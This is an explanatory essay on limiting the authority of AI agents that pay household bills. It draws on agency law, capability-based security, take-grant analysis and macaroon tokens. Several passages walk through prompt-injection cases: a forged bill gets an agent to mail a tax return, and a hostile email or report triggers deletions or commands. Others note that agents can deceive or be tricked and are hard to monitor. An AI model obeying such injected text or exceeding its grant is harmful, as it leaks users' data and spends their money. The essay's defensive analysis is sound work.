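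She still owes the company $696 if the assistant had apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes he is authorized and, as the American Law Institute requires, that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. If the householder once told the electricity company that her assistant manages the account, the company can reasonably assume that he may agree to payment terms. The plan then binds her, and she has to seek compensation from him for the loss. If the company has only the assistant's word that he acts for her, he has no apparent authority, and the plan doesn't bind her unless she later approves it.

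Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets principals act through others but keeps them from escaping the consequences of their choices. According to Desai and Riedl, without this protection principals could keep the good bargains their legal agents made and disown the bad ones, and third parties would stop dealing with legal agents.

If the householder had privately told the assistant never to accept payment plans, he would lack actual authority to accept one, but the electricity company could still rely on what she had told it. Similarly, a limit that appears only in an AI agent's prompt may do little to protect her against third parties. A limit that the company can see is much better, because the company could not reasonably believe in authority that the grant expressly excludes. Desai and Riedl point out that software can require a third party to learn who the principal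 is and how far the authority extends. The law instead relies on legal agents to disclose this, and gives them a reason to by making them liable if they don't. For example, if the assistant signs the payment plan in his own name without mentioning the householder, the company can hold him to it. An AI agent cannot be a party to the contract, so that incentive is missing.

A shared password creates a harder case, because the bank may think it is dealing with the householder herself. Suppose the assistant uses her login to take out a loan that she has forbidden. Under the American Law Institute's estoppel rule, a person is liable if she carelessly leads someone to believe that a transaction is on her account and he is harmed by justifiably relying on that belief. The bank could argue that she caused its mistake by sharing the password. Banking statutes and the account's terms might lead to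 a different result, but she could still be liable for the loan even though she forbade it.

### Duties that fill gaps in instructions

A legal agent owes the principal fiduciary duties, which require him to put her interests first in the matters she has entrusted to him, so the householder doesn't have to tell her assistant not to take bribes. Kolt quotes the Restatement's explanation that, because of these duties, a principal doesn't need to attach explicit prohibitions to every grant of authority.

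The duty of loyalty requires the assistant to act for the householder's benefit in everything connected with the job. He may not take a commission from an energy company for signing her up, represent that company in its dealings with her, or use her bank statements for his own ends. According to the American Law Institute, she can consent to such conduct only if the assistant acts in good faith and tells her the material facts. Her consent must also cover either a specific act or a type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work. A householder who clicks through an AI company's terms of service, with a vague line about payments from "partners", has probably not given consent that meets these conditions.

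He must also use the care, competence and diligence that legal agents normally use in similar circumstances. Desai and Riedl add that special skills raise the standard, so an accountant has to be more careful with the household's taxes than a cousin who helps out on weekends. Obedience means staying within his actual authority and following the householder's lawful instructions. Disclosure means making a reasonable effort to pass on facts that she would want to know or that bear on his work for her. (He also has to keep accounts, which helps her check his work later.)

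These duties would have prevented the expensive payment plan, even though the householder's original instruction mentioned none of them. A careful assistant would have compared $96 with $25, and a loyal one would not have accepted the plan just to get off the phone. The duty of disclosure required him to tell her that the account was short while she could still move money into it.

A programmer can turn some of these duties into rules for an AI agent, such as an alert when the balance won't cover the next bill. Loyalty is harder to turn into a rule, partly because the AI agent's maker has its own interests. Kolt notes that for-profit companies develop the most advanced AI agents, and that an AI agent might use a customer's confidential information to create personalized marketing or train new models.

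### A statutory menu of authority

A power of attorney is a document in which a principal authorizes someone to deal with her property. Many people need one for an aging parent or a long absence, but few could write a complete list of powers. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) drafted for American states to adopt, provides an optional form that lists thirteen subjects, including real property, taxes, retirement plans and "banks and other financial institutions". The principal initials the subjects she wants, or "all preceding subjects". The Act fully defines the powers each subject covers, and she can modify them in a space for special instructions.

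The short headings are convenient but broad. A householder might initial the heading for banks so that her assistant can pay the bills, but NCCUSL's definition also lets him borrow money, pledge her belongings as security, open and close accounts, and obtain credit cards. This is nearly as much as he could do with her bank login. The heading "personal and family maintenance" suits the task better because it refers to a purpose, maintaining the family's customary standard of living. It covers housing costs, food and the usual vacations, but it also lets him open new credit accounts.

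Unless the principal says otherwise, every heading also includes incidental powers to make contracts, settle claims, hire advisers and read communications meant for her. An AI agent with that last power could read the password-reset links in the household's mailbox. If two headings overlap, the broader one controls. NCCUSL intended general authority to be comprehensive, so that the lack of some minor power wouldn't stop a legal agent from acting. Least privilege calls for the opposite default. Broad headings are less dangerous with a human legal agent, who still owes fiduciary duties and whom the principal can sue.

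The Act makes an exception for eight actions, one of which states may leave out. A legal agent may take them only if the document expressly says so, and initialing every subject on the form isn't enough. They include making gifts, changing who will receive an insurance payout or a retirement account, creating or revoking a trust, and delegating the authority to someone else. NCCUSL singles them out because of the risk they pose to the principal's property and estate plan. Before drafting the Act, NCCUSL's advisers surveyed specialist lawyers and received 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions. More than 70% agreed that authority to make gifts should require express words. A 1988 model act had let a legal agent name an insurance beneficiary under its general heading for insurance, and the 2006 Act moved that power to the express list. The Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant*,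 in force in its present form since September 2024, also requires express authority for gifts, beneficiary changes and delegation.

Even when a legal agent has express power to make gifts, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act by default caps gifts to each recipient at the annual amount exempt from federal gift tax. Each gift must also fit the principal's objectives or, if the legal agent doesn't know them, her best interest, judged partly by her history of giving. Unless the power of attorney allows it, a legal agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant may not use any of the eight powers to give her property to himself or his dependents.

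### What an AI agent's menu should set apart

Everyday management of someone's money rarely requires making gifts or changing beneficiaries, and a single gift or change can move a large sum that is hard to recover. Delegation gives authority to someone the principal didn't choose. An AI agent's menu of permissions should single out acts for the same reasons, although a digital account has some weak points that a paper power of attorney doesn't.

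| Restricted under the Act | Counterpart for a bill-paying AI agent |
|---|---|
| Making a gift | Paying anyone to whom the household owes nothing |
| Changing a beneficiary | Changing a payee's bank details, or the email address used to recover an account |
| Delegating authority | Giving another AI agent access to the account |
| Waiving a survivor's benefit or disclaiming property | Giving up a refund, or accepting terms that release a legal claim |
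| Benefiting the legal agent or his dependents | Buying from the AI agent's maker, or from a firm that pays it commission |

The AI agent's restricted list should also include some powers that the Act leaves under general headings. The clearest is borrowing, including through payment plans, because it commits the household to future payments. Others are deleting records, sending private information outside the household and changing the AI agent's own limits. NCCUSL could leave borrowing under the heading for banks because a human legal agent is answerable for a bad loan. An AI agent isn't, so the householder should have to decide separately whether it may borrow.

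She would make this decision when setting up the grant, so she wouldn't have to approve every transaction. She could allow only payment plans that cost no more than the fee they avoid. That limit would have blocked the $696 plan but still let the AI agent accept an interest-free one. The restricted list has to be short, however, because people who face forty warnings will probably click through all of them.

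### Can software be a legal agent?

The Restatement's drafters thought a computer program could not be a legal agent. Kolt quotes their comment that "[a]t present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A legal agent must be a person or organization with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, and must consent to the role. Desai and Riedl agree that software cannot consent, and fear that treating it as a person would let companies avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this argument.

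Kolt observes that the drafters cited only one article supporting their position and none of the earlier work opposing it. Matthew Scherer, for example, argues that agency law already accounts for legal agents having intelligence and discretion and sometimes departing from instructions. Simon Chesterman replies that agency law stops being useful just when AI systems become most troublesome. A principal is generally not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so responsibility for them would fall on a system that cannot bear it.

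Better software alone probably would not change the rule, though the words "at present" suggest it might. A corporation can be a legal agent because the law gives it the capacity to own property and be sued. Legislatures or courts would have to grant a program that capacity, however intelligent it became.

The comment's weakest premise is that an AI agent resembles other instruments closely enough for its user to be responsible for whatever it does. A typewriter produces only what its user types, whereas an AI agent might choose a payment plan that nobody had mentioned. If its choice counts as the householder's own act, the $696 plan binds her even where a human assistant's lack of authority would have protected her. The phrase "the persons who use them" is also unclear, because the householder and the company that runs the agent for her both use the agent. The tribunal's case was easier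 because Air Canada had deployed the chatbot to deal with its own customers.

### Incentives and monitoring

Kolt sets aside the question of legal status and uses agency law, along with the economics of what goes wrong when one party acts for another, to diagnose problems with AI agents. In an example he borrows from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to market it, so the AI agent has to use discretion. The user will know less than the AI agent about what it is doing, and may not know whose interests it serves or which other AI agents it has recruited.

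Employers and investors deal with such problems partly through incentives, such as bonuses, dismissal and lawsuits. Kolt argues that these don't carry over to AI agents, because an AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money, freedom or reputation. The philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that programming an agent to care about its own wealth would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that incentives address bad motives, while AI agents often fail because they lack competence.

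Kolt also doubts that monitoring will be effective. AI agents may act too fast and in too many places for people to follow, and some of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. If a person has to check every step, there is little point in delegating the task. Other AI systems could do the checking, but Kolt warns that they could fail in the same ways.

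Kolt's case against incentives is weakest in assuming that they have to work on the AI agent itself. They can work on the company that makes or runs it, which would have a good reason to prevent unauthorized payments if it had to refund them. Kolt recognizes this elsewhere. He cites research suggesting that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations, and his proposals include liability for developers and operators.

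The point about competence is also getting weaker. Desai and Riedl cite Anthropic's report that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026. As AI agents get better at carrying out tasks, a larger share of the remaining failures will probably come from pursuing the wrong aim. Kolt himself cites evidence that AI systems can deceive people. His doubts about monitoring are more persuasive for business strategy than for paying bills, where a bank's server can keep up however quickly the AI agent sends requests.

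### Agency law as a specification

Desai and Riedl criticize Kolt for judging AI agents by methods designed to discipline people. They treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for ways to satisfy it in software. For example, the requirement that third parties know a legal agent's authority becomes a requirement that an electricity company's system can read the limits of the AI agent's authority.

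Desai and Riedl rely first on application programming interfaces (APIs), which define the requests that one program will accept from another. An AI agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for at most $4 each can do so only if the store's system accepts the order. Desai and Riedl argue that online commerce already has good ways to handle transactions between strangers at a distance, including credit cards and buyer protection, and that these will restrain AI agents too.

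Their second tool is alignment training, which shapes a model's behavior to fit what people want even when their instructions are incomplete. They find no equivalent of loyalty or conflicts of interest in computer science's theory of agents, and propose adding these concepts to the training. They also want AI agents to explain their actions before and after taking them, so users can prevent or correct mistakes.

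The weakest premise here is that an interface run by the seller will keep an AI agent to the user's purpose. The electricity company's system would accept the $696 plan because the request is valid and earns the company $96. Desai and Riedl's own example is a small shop that Anthropic let an AI agent run. The agent turned down good offers, sold items at a loss and fell for customers' tricks about stocking tungsten cubes, though a payment system could have processed every one of those sales correctly.

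Some AI agents don't need the seller to provide an interface for them. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a browser much as a person does. An AI agent with a customer's password can use a bank's website in the same way, even if the bank objects.

Keeping an AI agent to its purpose would therefore depend largely on alignment training, which makes good behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as the prompt-injection tests described earlier showed. Desai and Riedl also maintain that software can be made to inform its principal with "little room to disobey". That is true of a bank server that alerts the householder after each payment. It is much less certain of a model's account of its own reasons, because Kolt notes that researchers still don't know how to establish what an AI agent knows or whether it reports this accurately. The householder should therefore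 rely on training only for choices that the bank's limits leave open, such as whether to pay a bill today or on Friday.

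## Capability-based security and the confused deputy

A bank's server can enforce a limit on an AI agent only if it can determine which limit applies to a request. When the agent logs in as the householder, the server looks up her permissions and gives the agent all of them. Capability-based security puts the permission in the request instead. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one resource and permits its holder to perform stated operations on it. A program can get a capability by creating the resource, by starting out with the capability or by receiving it from another holder, but not just by knowing the resource's name.

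Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT first described capabilities in 1966, when several people's programs were beginning to share one computer. In their design, each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to something the computation could use, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in Henry Levy's survey of capability-based computers, a program could start a subordinate program and delegate limited authority to it by copying a capability to it with specified access rights. The program could later revoke that authority by deleting the capability from the subordinate's list.

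### One matrix, two ways to store it

An access-control list stores one column of the household's access matrix, and a list of capabilities stores one row:

| Access-control list, kept with the checking account | Capabilities, kept for the AI agent |
|---|---|
| Householder: see balance, pay anyone, borrow, close | Mailbox: read |
| AI agent: see balance, pay listed payees | Checking account: see balance, pay listed payees |
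| | Payee list: read |

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access control lists and capabilities differ in how programs use permissions and in how those permissions change. Many computer scientists have thought the two equivalent because either can record every cell of the access matrix.

An access-control list contains the names of parties, so a program needs a separate way to name the resource it wants, such as a file name or an account number. A capability both names the resource and carries the permission to use it. Someone has to keep the names on a list up to date, so lists work best when the parties rarely change. Administrators therefore tend to list people and accounts rather than each running program, and an AI agent that exists for ten seconds ends up using its owner's entry. Whoever can change one entry in an access-control list can usually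 change them all, while the holder of a capability can pass on only that permission.

An AI agent that runs under its owner's identity has ambient authority, which means that the owner's permissions apply to everything the agent does. Miller and colleagues compare this to a building without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Visitors don't select which permission to use, so they can't decide to leave one unused.

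### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on a shared computer in the 1970s and lost its billing records because of ambient authority.

1. Customers used Tymshare's compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. They could name a file to receive debugging output.
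2. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on which language features people used. The compiler was to write them to a file called STAT in its own directory, so the staff gave it a license to write to any file there.
3. The same directory contained BILL, the file of billing information.
4. A customer with no permission to change BILL learned its name, and gave that name to the compiler as the place for his debugging output.
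5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler's license covered the directory and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources. Its programmers meant it to write statistics under its own license and debugging output under the customer's permissions, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which authority it was using for each write.

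The obvious repairs failed. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse its own directory either, since some people had legitimate access to it. A special rule for BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and each new one would have required a change to the compiler. The engineers then added a command that let a program "switch hats" and declare whose authority it was using. This worked for two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more, and things other than files also needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

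With capabilities, the staff would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would give it one for his own output file instead of typing a name. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. The customer would have no capability for BILL, so he couldn't give the compiler one, and the compiler wouldn't have to check names.

Removing ambient authority is not quite enough to prevent the confused deputy problem. Miller and colleagues describe someone who carries separate keys but tries each one on a locked door until it opens. A stranger who chooses the door can still exploit every key on the ring. Tokens protect best when the name of a resource is inseparable from the permission to use it, so that anyone who names a resource must also hand over that permission.

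### The same trick with an AI agent

Suppose the bill-paying AI agent runs on the householder's computer under her identity, and can read her files and send email. It receives a message that looks like an electricity bill, in which the sender asks for last year's tax return "to confirm eligibility for the reduced tariff". The AI agent requests the file, the computer allows the request because it comes from the householder's own account, and the AI agent attaches the file to its reply. The sender could not open the tax return himself, but he named it and the householder unknowingly supplied the permission, just as the customer at Tymshare named a file and the compiler's license supplied the permission.

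If the AI agent held only the capabilities in the table, it could not open the tax return, even if the message named the file repeatedly and the agent believed the story about the tariff.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, argues that current software makes the problem worse. Many AI agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside programs. An AI agent connected to a mail server, a database and a command line can use all three at any time, so a hostile email can trigger a command that has nothing to do with email. Semgrep proposes that an AI agent request capabilities for each task. To summarize quarterly reports, it might receive permission to read one folder for five minutes. If a report contains an instruction to delete all files, the AI agent may try to obey, but the server will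 refuse.

That example works because the task needs no dangerous permission. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. They modeled programs that run with different levels of authority and defined a program as free of these attacks if, for each protected item, the attacker either cannot influence what the program writes there or could have written the same thing himself. Capabilities stop an attacker who names the target, as the Tymshare customer did, but not one who influences how a deputy uses a permission it already holds. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted program copies a value from a place the attacker can write to into a place he can't. Capabilities alone prevent all the attacks only under restrictions that, Rajani and colleagues concede,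 make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They therefore also propose tracking where each value came from.

If a forged bill charges the household $390 instead of $120, a capability to pay the electricity company will still allow the payment, because the bill names no forbidden resource. The compiler was also safer because its code fixed which capability served which purpose, whereas an AI agent's model makes that choice each time, after reading whatever strangers have sent. This is a good reason to give the agent few capabilities at once, even when each is narrow.

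### Narrowing a capability with a wrapper

A holder can pass on less than it has by putting a small program, or wrapper, in front of the resource. Programmers call this attenuation. In capability-based programming languages a capability is simply a reference to an object, and using the resource means calling one of the object's functions. The householder's account might offer functions to see the balance, pay, borrow and close the account. This wrapper passes on two of them:

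```
function makeBillPayer(account, payees, budget):
    remaining = budget

    function balance():
        return account.balance()

    function pay(payee, amount):
        if payee is not in payees: refuse
        if amount <= 0 or amount > remaining: refuse
        remaining = remaining - amount
        account.pay(payee, amount)

    return { balance, pay }
```

The householder calls `makeBillPayer` with her account, a list of three payees and a budget of $2,000, and gives the result to the AI agent. The agent can call `balance` and `pay`. It cannot borrow, because none of the references it holds give it access to the account's borrowing function, and it cannot reset `remaining`, which exists only inside the wrapper.

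The result offers the same two functions that `makeBillPayer` needs from an account, so the AI agent can wrap it again. It could give a second agent a version that pays only the water company, up to $60. If the first agent set that limit to $5,000 by mistake, the second still could not spend more than the first had left, because every payment passes through both wrappers. A wrapper can also combine permissions. Semgrep describes one that uses a camera, a clock, a location sensor and a signing key to produce authenticated photographs, without giving its user the raw camera images.

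All this depends on where the wrapper runs. The AI agent cannot reach a wrapper on the bank's server. But if the wrapper runs on the householder's laptop, an agent that can write and run its own code might find the bank password in the computer's memory and bypass the wrapper.

### Choosing a file as a way of granting it

Permission requests annoy people partly because they repeat a decision the person has already made. The householder tells a program which file to open, then has to answer a separate prompt about whether the program may open files. A file chooser can combine the two steps. When the AI agent needs a document, the operating system displays the householder's files in a window that the agent can neither see nor control. When she clicks on the water bill, the operating system opens it and gives the agent access to that file alone.

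UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, repairs Hardy's compiler in a similar way. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, the number a program on a Unix-type system uses to refer to an open file. A program can't gain access to a new file by guessing a number, so the compiler can write only to what the launcher gave it.

The pattern fails if the AI agent can make the choice itself. Some AI agents work by moving the mouse and typing, and Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that injected instructions can redirect such an interface. If the AI agent can click in the file chooser, the sender of a hostile message can in effect choose the file. The operating system must therefore accept clicks in the file chooser only from the householder's own mouse, and she has to be there to make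 them.

### Seven properties of sharing

Marc Stiegler, a capability researcher, identified the features of everyday sharing, such as lending a car or handing over an errand, that computer systems often lack. Bucci and colleagues list seven of these features. The last two columns of this table compare access-control lists, as ordinary systems use them, with capabilities.

| Property | What it requires | Access-control list | Capabilities |
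|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | delegating without undue delay | only while someone who can edit the list is available | yes |
| Attenuated | sharing part of one's permissions | yes, if the list distinguishes that part | yes |
| Chained | passing on a delegated permission | usually not | yes |
| Composable | using grants from different sources in one request | partly; the program cannot keep them apart | yes |
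| Revocable | withdrawing a grant | yes | yes, if the design provides for it, as with a forwarder the grantor can switch off |
| Accountable | letting each delegator name a responsible party | partly | only if the system records each grant |
| Cross-organization | working between organizations that don't trust each other | poorly; each must recognize the other's identities | yes, with signed tokens |

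Bucci and colleagues show how access control lists fail to combine chained delegation with accountability. Suppose Alice lets Bob read a file, and Bob wants Carol's help with it. He has to ask Alice to add Carol to the list, and if Alice is away, he will probably lend Carol his password. If Alice does add Carol, the log records her change but not Bob's request. Alice may then not know whom to hold responsible if Carol misuses the file. Capabilities let Bob delegate directly, but they don't produce a record by themselves. If Bob gives Carol an exact copy of his token, the file's server cannot tell them apart, just as if they shared a password.

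Revocation was added to the list later. Karp (2026) explains in *Delegation technologies*, a discussion on a mailing list for capability designers, that Stiegler named six properties and forgot this one. Another participant, Matt Rice, objected that revocation is only attenuation to nothing. Karp, who edits the Bucci draft, answered that he knew of no system that could narrow a capability after granting it, so revocation needs its own mechanism. Karp's distinction is more useful to a householder, because the wrapper above narrows what the AI agent receives but gives the householder no way to revoke it.

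### Can a permission ever reach the wrong party?

If holders can pass permissions on, the householder might want to know where hers could end up. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) makes this question precise. Its model has an access matrix and a fixed set of commands. Each command checks for certain permissions, then makes changes such as adding or deleting a permission, party or resource. A starting matrix is unsafe for a permission if some sequence of commands could put that permission into a cell that didn't have it. The householder first removes from the matrix everyone she trusts not to pass the permission on, including herself, because otherwise her own power to share it would make every answer "unsafe".

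Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every matrix and every set of commands. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape of cells. Each cell is represented by a party in the matrix, and each party is the "owner" of the next, so that they form a line. A permission that a party holds over itself stands for the symbol in its cell, and another marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one move, creating a new party when the machine needs more tape. A particular permission appears only if the machine reaches its final state. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so none can decide safety for every protection system.

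Banning the creation of new parties and resources makes the question answerable, but it remains as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The paper gives an algorithm for systems whose commands each make a single change, though its authors admit that these are not very realistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the paper's analysis of how hard this restricted case is.)

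Other restrictions help much more. The take-grant model, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, develops, draws parties and resources as points and permissions as labeled arrows between them. It fixes four rules:

- Take: a party with a "take" arrow to another point may copy permissions that the point holds.
- Grant: a party with a "grant" arrow to another point may give it permissions of its own.
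- Create: a party may create a new point and hold any permissions over it.
- Remove: a party may give up permissions it holds.

If every point is an active party, someone can obtain a permission exactly when another party already has it and a path of take or grant arrows, each pointing in either direction, connects the two. Passive resources such as files complicate the condition, but a computer can still check it in time proportional to the size of the diagram. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) presented an early result of this kind.

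Two cooperating parties can pass permissions in both directions even if only one of them is allowed to give permissions to the other. Suppose a householder lets a bookkeeping AI agent give permissions to a bill-paying AI agent, but not the reverse. The bookkeeper wants to read the mailbox, which only the bill payer can do. It creates a folder and gives the bill payer permission to put things in it. The bill payer puts its mailbox permission there, and the bookkeeper takes it out.

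Snyder also examines theft, where a party acquires a permission without any original holder granting it to anyone. An active party can steal a permission when it can get a "take" arrow to a holder. Access to the mailbox that receives the bank's password-reset links works much like such an arrow.

Despite the undecidability theorem, it is sometimes possible to verify what an AI agent may do. Harrison and colleagues stress that it may still be possible to prove that a particular system, or a whole class of systems, is safe. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, object to the "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever owners decide who gets access, and give an efficient algorithm for one well-known scheme of this type. The theorem is a reason for designers to keep to a few fixed rules for passing permissions around, so that safety can still be checked, rather than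 let AI agents or the companies that run them invent new ones.

Another advantage of take-grant analysis is that it assumes everyone will cooperate with the attacker, so nobody has to predict whether a model will resist a clever message. But the analysis is only as accurate as its diagram, which has to include the reset links. It also covers only the movement of permissions. An AI agent that is allowed to read a tax return and send email can leak the return's contents without passing on any permission.

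### Leaks, go-betweens and older services

Critics have long argued that capabilities spread out of control. In 1984 the security researcher W. E. Boebert described a system with secret and less secret levels. Alice, at the lower level, has a capability to write to memory at that level. She stores it where Bob, at the higher level, can read it, and Bob uses it to copy secrets down to her level. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data. In most capability systems, permission to write data doesn't include permission to write a capability, so Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has one that lets her send capabilities to him.

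Miller and colleagues' reply to Boebert is convincing for the operating systems they had in mind, but much less so for AI agents on the web. They accept that Boebert was right about systems where a capability is just a string of characters. Web tokens are usually such strings, and an AI agent can paste one into an email. Bucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents can keep secrets from someone who asks cleverly enough. They report Karp's proposal for an enforcer, a conventional program that holds the secrets and uses them on the AI agent's behalf. The AI agent would ask the enforcer to "pay the water bill" and never see the token. This restores the separation between capabilities and data, since a stranger who learned the phrase could do nothing with it.

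Keeping the token hidden doesn't stop its holder from acting for someone else. If the householder forbids her AI agent to delegate, it can still make a payment whenever a second AI agent asks. Bucci and colleagues consider bans on delegation harmful because a holder who cannot delegate will share a secret or relay requests, and the records will no longer show who was responsible. Access-control lists can't prevent this either, so it is hardly a reason to prefer them. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act forbids a legal agent to delegate without express authority, but he can be sued for doing so. For an AI agent, it seems better to permit and record delegation of narrower grants, and to cut off communication where a leak would be serious. The AI agent in the household's matrix can read mail but not send it, which removes the easiest way for it to leak anything.

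The hardest objection to answer is that few existing services accept capabilities. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog sympathetic to the idea, attributes some of the resistance to academic tribalism and to engineers' dislike of hearing that they are doing everything wrong. Another obstacle is that banks, mail providers and shops have built their systems around accounts. Bucci and colleagues expect that MCP servers connecting AI agents to such services will keep relying on the user's identity. Zhu and Cai's review of work up to August 2026 still lists capability-based permissions as a research topic, and finds that the new protocols for connecting AI agents do not establish trustworthy delegation.

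Semgrep suggests a gradual change in which services first advertise the capabilities they offer, then accept them, and finally require them. During the middle stage, a request without a capability would fall back on the user's ordinary permissions. This is a serious gap, because an AI agent under an attacker's influence could leave the capability out. Hardy had already seen systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms and sometimes suffered more from the combined drawbacks than they gained. He had better results when he built on capabilities from the start. He had feared that they would fill most of the computer's storage, but they replaced so many special rules that the systems were usually smaller.

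Semgrep understates what OAuth can do by treating it only as a check on whether a user may use a server. An OAuth token can carry a narrow scope, and one that permits payments from one account to one payee is close to a capability. But many tokens permit an operation on everything the user owns. The AI agent then has to name the particular account or file separately, and a hostile message can supply that name.

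If a householder's bank offers no access narrower than her login, she could run a small program that holds the login and gives the AI agent only the two functions in the wrapper. This would limit the agent as long as it could not access the program's memory. The program would still be impersonating her to the bank, and storing her password would carry the usual risks.

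## Passing authority down a chain of agents

The household's AI agent suspects that a misread meter has made the latest electricity bill too high. It hires a bill checker, an AI agent run by another company, to correct the error and pay what the household owes. The bill checker then asks a payment agent at a third company to make the payment. The householder chose only her own agent, but she now depends on a delegation chain, the series of grants of authority that leads from her to the payment agent.

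When a program starts another program on the same computer, one operating system can control what both do. Here, the bank has no knowledge of the bill checker, the householder has no contract with the company behind it, and the payment agent may exist for only a few seconds. Instructions can also lose their meaning along the way. For example, "settle the bill" could easily become "pay the bill as printed". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that each AI agent in a long chain may carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding reaches the end unchallenged.

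The basic safeguard is that each grant must fit inside the one before it. Let G₀ be all the requests that the householder herself may make to her bank, G₁ those her AI agent may make, G₂ those the bill checker may make, and G₃ those the payment agent may make. The rule is then:

```
G₃ ⊆ G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀
```

Every request in G₃ must also be in G₂, and so on up the chain. Even a malicious payment agent could then use its grant only to do things the household's own AI agent could have done. The rule doesn't limit what the other companies do with information they receive. The bank needs a way to check that the rule has been followed without knowing the companies involved.

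### Building a token that only gets narrower

A macaroon is a token that carries a list of restrictions, called caveats. Any holder can add caveats but not remove them, and the service that issued the macaroon accepts only requests that satisfy every caveat. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presented the design as an improvement on cookies, the tokens websites use to recognize logged-in browsers.

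The design relies on a keyed hash function, HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short string called a signature. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature. Without the key, nobody can produce the right signature for a new message, and nobody can work backwards from a signature to its key. A macaroon uses each signature as the key for the next one:

```
s₀ = HMAC(K,  id)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
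s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃)
```

K is a secret key that only the bank knows, `id` is a random serial number that lets the bank find K, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the caveats. The token contains the serial number, the caveats so far and the latest signature, but none of the earlier signatures. The household's token takes three steps:

| Step | Who adds the caveat | Caveat | Signature in the token | Who receives it |
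|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank | operation = pay a bill | s₁ | household's AI agent |
| 2 | Household's AI agent | payee = electricity company | s₂ | bill checker |
| 3 | Bill checker | amount ≤ $120 and time before Friday | s₃ | payment agent |

Only step 1 involves the bank. To pay the bill, the payment agent sends the bank its request with the serial number, the three caveats and s₃. The bank looks up K, recomputes the four signatures in order and compares the last one with s₃. If they match, nobody has tampered with the list, and the bank then checks the request against each caveat.

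Suppose the payment agent tries to pay $5,000. To delete the third caveat or raise its cap to $5,000, the agent would need s₂, and it has only s₃. It can use s₃ as the key to sign a new caveat, "amount ≤ $5,000", but the $120 cap stays on the list and the bank enforces both. The containment rule holds even if a language model in the chain makes a bad decision.

The token has some weak points. The bill checker still has its own wider token, and the payment agent might persuade it to hand that over. Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it, unless a caveat ties it to something like a network address. The bank checks the caveats against one request at a time, so three payments of $120 would each pass. To cap their sum, the bank has to keep a running total for the serial number.

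A caveat can also require evidence from somebody else, which Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. The household's AI agent could require the electricity company to confirm that an invoice is genuine:

1. The AI agent creates a fresh key. It encrypts one copy for the electricity company, together with the condition to check, and another for the bank, and puts both in the caveat.
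2. The electricity company checks the invoice and uses the fresh key to sign a short-lived macaroon of its own, called a discharge.
3. The payment agent attaches the discharge to its request, and the bank uses its copy of the key to verify it.

The bank doesn't need a prior arrangement with the electricity company for this. Such a caveat would stop payment on a forged bill, but not on a genuine bill with a wrong meter reading.

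### Certificates and OAuth tokens

Signed certificates can enforce the same rule using public-key cryptography. Each party signs with a secret key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. The bank signs a certificate that lets the household's AI agent pay bills. The AI agent signs a narrower one for the bill checker, and the bill checker signs an even narrower one for the payment agent. The payment agent presents all three certificates and signs its request with its own key.

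The authorization server fixes the scope of an ordinary OAuth token when it issues the token. An AI agent that wants to pass on less authority than it holds must ask the server to exchange its token for a narrower one.

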